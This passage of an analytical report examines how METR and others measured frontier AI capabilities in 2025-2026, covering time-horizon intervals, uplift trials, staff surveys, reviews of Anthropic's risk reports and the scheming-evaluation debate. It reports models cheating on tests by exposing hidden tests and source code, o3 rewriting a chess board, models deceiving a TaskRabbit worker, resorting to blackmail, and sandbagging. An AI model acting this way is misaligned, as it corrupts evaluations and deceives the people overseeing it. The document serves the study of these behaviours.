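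The bootstrap can only redraw the tasks METR already has. New tasks may be systematically harder or easier, and METR thinks this happened with its new suite in January. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which was still within its old interval. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower end of 4.0. These shifts also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

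### Why the range widens for the strongest models

METR can only locate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, if it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is five and a half times the estimate, while the estimate is less than two and a half times the lower end. The model's successes on shorter tasks showed that its horizon was unlikely to be much lower, but it failed too few longer tasks to rule out a much higher one.

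According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and *β* is 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 2.2 of them on average, and one with a 24-hour horizon on 2.9, so doubling the horizon would add less than one expected success. The tasks of 8 to 16 hours also help to distinguish the two models, but researchers estimated most of those tasks' lengths.

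By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That figure is a lower bound, so the true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Plotting it as a point at 16 hours would probably understate the model's horizon and make recent progress look slower than it was.

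### How much the modelling choices matter

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistics and then studied how other reasonable choices would have changed its estimates. A penalty term had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls more slowly, so for a strong model it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

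The 20 March study of other choices focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because the data constrained that model's estimate least. Each row below shows the result of one change.

| Change to the corrected method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the recorded task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
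| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because a better record produces a lower estimate. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Including them therefore makes the fitted curve shallower, and the results on the longest tasks don't constrain it enough to prevent a higher 50% horizon. Without the easy failures, the curve gets steeper and the 50% horizon drops, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than 2 hours. METR also tried giving every model the same slope. This version predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any alternative METR tested, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

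The adjustment for task lengths addresses a bias caused by errors in those lengths. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks recorded as longest will have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR puts little trust in the exact figure, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

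Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6. Most of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the drop reflects only how much a few tasks can move the result, rather than leaked answers.

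All these estimates stay inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the changes lower the estimate for the strongest models, and the interval does not account for errors in task lengths or for the choice of curve. The true value was therefore more likely to be below 12 hours than the published interval suggested.

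### Working from a range in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment

An evaluator can use such a wide range without first settling on one number. In November 2025, for example, METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast or survive on their own outside human control. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

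METR then looked for ways it might have set the estimate too low. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes gave an estimate of about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Doing both gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an error range that reached 17.4 hours. METR pointed out that it had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, so leaving them out could hardly have lowered the estimate. None of the results changed its conclusion.

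METR projected six months ahead by using the bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs of current horizon and growth rate. It moved each starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release. It then projected each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other reasonable projections gave different results, METR adopted a rounder bound of 20 hours.

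METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger required, because agents usually do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hard programming tasks lasting an hour still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold acceleration of research would also leave people almost no time to check the agents' work. METR's conclusion held across the whole range, so it depended little on the central estimate.

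The bound still depended on assumptions that the bootstrap could not test. METR relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, for example that the company knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. It also assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. By February 2026, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the April worst case. This does not refute the projection, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had meanwhile moved to a task suite on which GPT-5 scored 55% higher. But the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times the 20-hour bound, so METR could not have repeated the argument for that model.

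### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and how it treated cheating made far more difference. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

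| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. This understates a strong model's ability when it takes a shortcut it doesn't need. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it never did, although finding a way into hidden source code also takes some skill. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

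If METR caught most of the cheating, the model's ability without cheating probably lies between the lowest and highest estimates, but the runs do not show where. The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours does not reflect this uncertainty, because it is calculated with the scoring rule fixed. Repeating the test might have helped, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often models cheat.

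METR did not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It reached this conclusion because scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

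This conclusion also requires that the best existing models could not automate AI research. METR did not argue for that in its summary of the evaluation, but it had grounds to believe it from its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not an exception is indirect. A trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, but it cannot show whether a particular model is unusual. METR's best-known evidence for the trend is also the time horizon, the measurement that had just failed. The benchmark scores are better evidence about this particular model. METR did not report whether anyone had checked them for cheating, but cheating would have made the scores too high, which would not undermine METR's conclusion. The conclusion would be undermined if the model had deliberately underperformed or if the benchmarks were too easy to show a large improvement.

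The evidence therefore supports METR's judgement that the model had probably not reached the level, but it does not rule the capability out. METR wrote only that it did "not believe" the model had reached the level. Later evidence also suggests that agents are far from replacing a research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update based on the company's internal data, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

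### Errors that no interval covers

More data of the same kind would narrow METR's intervals but would not correct an unsuitable scoring rule or poor elicitation. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, its preliminary estimate of the horizon was under one hour, below the entire interval it had obtained with its own scaffold. The tasks were not exactly the same, but even a careful evaluator who had used only Codex would have published an error range around an estimate that was too low.

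The hardest error to correct is that the tasks may not represent the work people care about. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points out, as METR had acknowledged, that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require care with limited resources. He also objects that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those testers were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be wrong by a similar factor. The growth rate could still be right if that factor was about the same for short and long tasks.

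OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with real work. If each success rate applies to a task in the middle of its range, a logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over 2 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested four months earlier, was 11.3 hours. Part of this gap may come from how the hours are counted. METR's times are for someone new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the project well, the same work counts as fewer hours. The rest of the gap is presumably because real research is messier than METR's test tasks.

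Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures clearly support the first claim, but whether they support the second depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The same rough calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for March, so that horizon more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so they only weakly suggest that agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

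### METR's estimates since September 2026

METR's next evaluation for a developer relied on much less testing. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

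Those questions address the danger more directly than a time horizon does, but five tasks are too few to support a narrow error range. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers, that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The external testing is weak support, since a short test might have given similar results if the true acceleration had been somewhat larger.

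METR returned to the question in the autumn with much deeper access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

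METR also rebuilt its test suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks far longer than the old ones and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did worse. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none useful.

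## What evaluators use when the tests run out

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators can no longer use fixed benchmarks to set upper bounds on what the best models can do. Until then, evaluators could point to tasks that every model failed, and developers could cite those failures when they released a model. Better elicitation might have changed the result, but a wide gap between what models could do and what the tests required was still reassuring. By February that gap had almost closed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks and had also saturated the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models could not automate AI research.

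METR could write harder tasks, but it would also need to know how long they take people. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. The researcher thought this alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. Writing the tasks would cost extra, and so would failed attempts, because METR calculates task lengths only from successful ones.

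Time is probably a tighter limit than money, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. On that trend, the best model would reach 32 hours after 1.4 doublings, or about six months, and would then complete half of the new tasks. Evaluators could spend much of those six months measuring how long the tasks take humans. The researcher expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. The longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 show that evaluators can still extend the range they measure, but on this trend models would soon outgrow each extension.

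Evaluators can avoid the expense of timing people on tasks by giving models problems that nobody has solved. Solving one is impressive, but evaluators learn little from a failure because every human expert has failed too. Each problem can also be used only once, since its solution may appear in later models' training data.

The researcher considered three substitutes for benchmarks: experiments on people who work with AI, the opinions of people who know the models, and outside review of a developer's private records. The essay pointed out that none of these can produce a reassuring upper bound if the model has the capability. The researcher thought evaluators should prepare for that case.

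### Uplift trials

Researchers can use uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, to study ordinary work as well as dangerous tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a well-known one in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

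Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Economics experts forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts forecast 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

This was an upper bound on how much AI helped, because even the most favourable end of the interval was a slight slowdown. It applied only to 16 people who knew their code unusually well and used the tools of early 2025. A novice, or someone starting a new project, might have gained a great deal from the same tools.

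METR ran a second trial later in 2025 and reported the newer data in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. This makes the estimated benefit too small, so the second trial could give at best a lower bound on the benefit, whereas the first had given an upper bound.

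Novices in a laboratory are easier to study in this respect because the organisers control what they can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic material.

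In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it.

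The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a summer, since an effect that large would have been obvious. It can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's small chance of success, which might matter for a weapon that could kill very many people. The results also appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended. Evaluators who must report before a new model's release can't wait that long, so they have to argue from a trial of older models.

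### Asking people how much AI helps them

Surveys are much faster. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcements. The median self-reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, according to the summary on METR's *Featured Research* page, which also says there are reasons to be sceptical of the size.

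METR's own developer trial gives one reason to doubt the gain reported in the survey. Participants in the trial believed that their work took 80% as long with AI as it would have without it, but it actually took 119% as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.49. If the survey's 349 respondents made an error of the same size, most or all of their reported gain would disappear, leaving somewhere between a 6% loss and a 34% improvement. This correction is only illustrative, because the survey asked about value instead of speed, the tools had improved, and people who have used AI for another year may judge its effects more accurately.

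The answers can be far higher inside a developer. During METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them with little effort in informal polls, and because a faster employee does not mean an equally faster company.

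The second reason would apply even if every answer were accurate. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that determines how quickly models improve, and has no effect on the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The whole process would then take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50), so the company would improve its models only about twice as fast, which is close to METR's estimate of the actual change.

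Surveys are poor at ruling out either a high or a low level of capability. They are more useful for showing evaluators where to look, because a sudden rise in one company's answers is a reason to ask for its records.

### Expert judgement of real work

Evaluators can also give an AI system a real piece of research and ask specialists to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

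The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers, and the authors who judged the work knew the questions better than anyone. They found that the agents could carry out the work without producing research that a specialist would accept, a distinction that a time horizon does not capture. METR found something similar in November, when its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

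Two rejections still give only a very weak upper bound on a system's success rate. A system with a 78% chance of satisfying the judges on each question would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. An author may also reject a competent answer because it differs from the one in the paper. To measure how often that happens, evaluators would need the same judges to assess human researchers' answers to the same questions. More cases would also help, but each requires an unpublished paper and a good deal of its authors' time.

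### The survey behind Anthropic's claim

Anthropic asked its own experts a more speculative question. Its February 2026 risk report used a survey of 16 employees as the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines that survey in detail.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. A larger survey would not have fixed this, so METR treated the missing options as a more serious fault than the small sample. It suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance",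 or letting people give any percentage.

Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. These explanations may be true, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If some respondents misread the question in each direction, correcting only the high answers makes the model look weaker than the staff believe it is. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

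One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed the more accurate statement that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR also suspected that the survey's wording would nudge employees towards low estimates. The title referred to ASL-4, one of Anthropic's stricter safety levels, and staff read in the opening line that the results would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. After its developer trial, METR also doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, and was especially sceptical of their views on the limits of a model they had barely used.

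Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all other research, assuming that a model would automate AI research before it automated, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also objected that partial automation could be dangerous too, because progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction.

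### How METR rated the argument

METR gave each of Anthropic's main claims up to three separate ratings. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and shared what it easily could. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The third rating is whether METR agrees with the claim, based on any evidence available to it. The table paraphrases the claims.

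| Anthropic's claim | Information | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
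| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |
| If Anthropic became less confident, its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |

If METR had given a single overall grade, it would have had to either endorse a weak argument or appear to dispute a conclusion it accepted. The separate ratings show that METR was uncertain about the second claim, which connects the model's limits to the level of risk, and that it accepted the third on other grounds.

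These ratings come from the second version of METR's review and apply to the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. The original version, which METR recommends, also found a significant problem with the information because of the miscounted answer. METR removed that criticism from the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. The table of updated ratings doesn't show that the problem had existed.

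The rating for reasoning also depends on METR's view of the conclusion. METR calls a flaw "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it only creates meaningful uncertainty. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the flaws critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The same reasoning can therefore get a better rating because evidence that Anthropic never cited supports its conclusion. Readers would learn more about the quality of a developer's arguments if METR rated the reasoning on its own and considered outside evidence only under the third heading.

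### What an absence of reports can show

The main outside evidence was METR's own test results and the model's record in public use. METR's time-horizon tasks were nearly saturated, however, and the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. The public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a scientific field that mattered for the risk. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient.

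A lack of public reports that a model has a capability is stronger evidence against that capability when such reports would be more likely if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 10% chance that a model can automate a field of research. If that ability would have an 80% chance of leading to a credible public report within three months, three months without one lower the evaluator's estimate to about 2%. If the chance of a report is only 30%, the estimate falls to about 7%.

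For ordinary users of Opus 4.6, the higher figure seems more realistic. Many scientists and companies had access to the model, and anyone who had automated a field with it would have had strong reasons to say so. METR was also looking for reports of a capability, which are easier to find than reports of harm, because honest users reveal what a model can do long before a malicious user succeeds in misusing it. The absence of reports is therefore significant evidence here.

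Evidence from public use deserves less weight when the people involved would keep quiet. A state laboratory or a criminal group would not announce its success, and a company that sped up its own AI research might treat the method as a trade secret. Public use also provides no evidence about models that the public can't use. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview.

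An absence of harm is even weaker evidence. In its March review of sabotage risk, METR based some of its confidence on several weeks of public use without a major incident. If serious incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, twelve weeks without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one every four weeks. An evaluator worried about an event that might happen once in ten years learns almost nothing from so short a period.

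People can also miss a problem for a long time. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen use of its models for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised an old assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders would have found no reports of a problem during those months.

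It was reasonable for METR to accept the conclusion about Opus 4.6, because it concerned a visible capability in a widely used model and METR had other evidence that supported it. The method does not work for models used only inside the company.

### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic's second risk report, in August, covered unreleased models as well as public ones. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is noted that it did so with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

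The question had shifted from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it could speed up research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this kind of acceleration.

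In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning, so a model can reach it before the risk becomes high.

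Part of the disagreement came from a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That estimate has a wide error range, so the true value could be on either side of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

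METR also had much better evidence than in May. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists what METR then received, including historical data on efficiency, the cost of running AI agents over time, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews. By contrast, METR's October review of another part of the same report used only the report's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

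The main public numbers come from the companion assessment of Anthropic's pace, in which METR compared how quickly scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Like the intervals for METR's earlier horizons, this one leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that it reflects only errors in each model's score, and that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering all its evidence, METR estimated that the pace had doubled for well-specified tasks, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

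An index of this kind can show that progress has sped up, but it can't show the most that a model can do or explain what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. That figure was a judgement rather than a measurement, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

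Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR might therefore still be right, but outsiders cannot check. METR confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

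The newer data make Ord's objection harder to sustain. Thezvi grants that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's analysis also included three newer models that Anthropic had not released, and with these the faster rate looks more lasting. But METR worked only from scores, records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

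The evidence that had reassured METR in May could not have settled this question, because until October no one could tell from public use of Claude what the unreleased models contributed to research inside Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold. It based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models, so the filing does not establish whether the July models had already crossed the threshold.

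## Whether an evaluator should err on the high or the low side

When an estimate is close to a capability threshold, an evaluator's preference for erring high or low can determine whether a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's estimate of its own research speed-up was close to such a threshold in August 2026.

An evaluator can lean towards low estimates, following evidential caution, or towards high ones, following the precautionary assumption. It can also report a best estimate with lower and upper bounds, and leave any safety margin to whoever acts on the finding.

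### Evidential caution

Defenders of evidential caution start from the ordinary scientific rule that anyone who claims an effect has to demonstrate it and rule out simpler explanations. They add that researchers often see what they hope or fear to see, so dramatic claims need strict tests. Defenders also have to assume that waiting is acceptable, because better experiments will eventually reveal a real capability.

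*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team from AISI, applies the rule and the warning about bias to research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments as evidence of language without checking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim, but he recorded the training sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the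 field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The team accepts some of the other evidence. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which the team considers enough to say that o3 often cheats. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and a model can make an unexpected move because it plays badly.

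Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is stronger for claims about propensity than for claims about capability. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The critics object that the model may only have been following instructions. That is a good reason not to conclude that models sandbag unprompted, but the study did show that a model can hide its knowledge selectively. An evaluator has to allow for that before inferring inability from failure.

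Several researchers who had run such experiments defended them in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critique lumped his work in with weaker studies, although AISI's team had credited his experiment with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, said the criticisms applied only to some papers. He also argued that AI changes so quickly that the field needs fast, less rigorous exploration as well as controlled experiments. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, defended its method. His team closed off a model's harmless options until the harmful one looked best, because they wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible.

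One clear case from Lynch's method is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. A claim about propensity requires evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, which the method can't provide.

Critics of AI safety research also misused the AISI paper. Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously, but David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser at the time, claimed the paper showed that the evaluations rested on a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines". Evaluators who are cautious about evidence can expect some readers to treat unproven claims as false.

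The assumption that it is safe to wait was reasonable for ape language, since nobody was harmed while Terrace reviewed his tapes. It is much weaker for a model that a developer plans to release next month, because a good uplift trial takes far longer than that. Evidential caution works well for scientific claims and for people deciding whether to rely on a model, but it is a poor rule for deciding on safeguards.

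### The precautionary assumption

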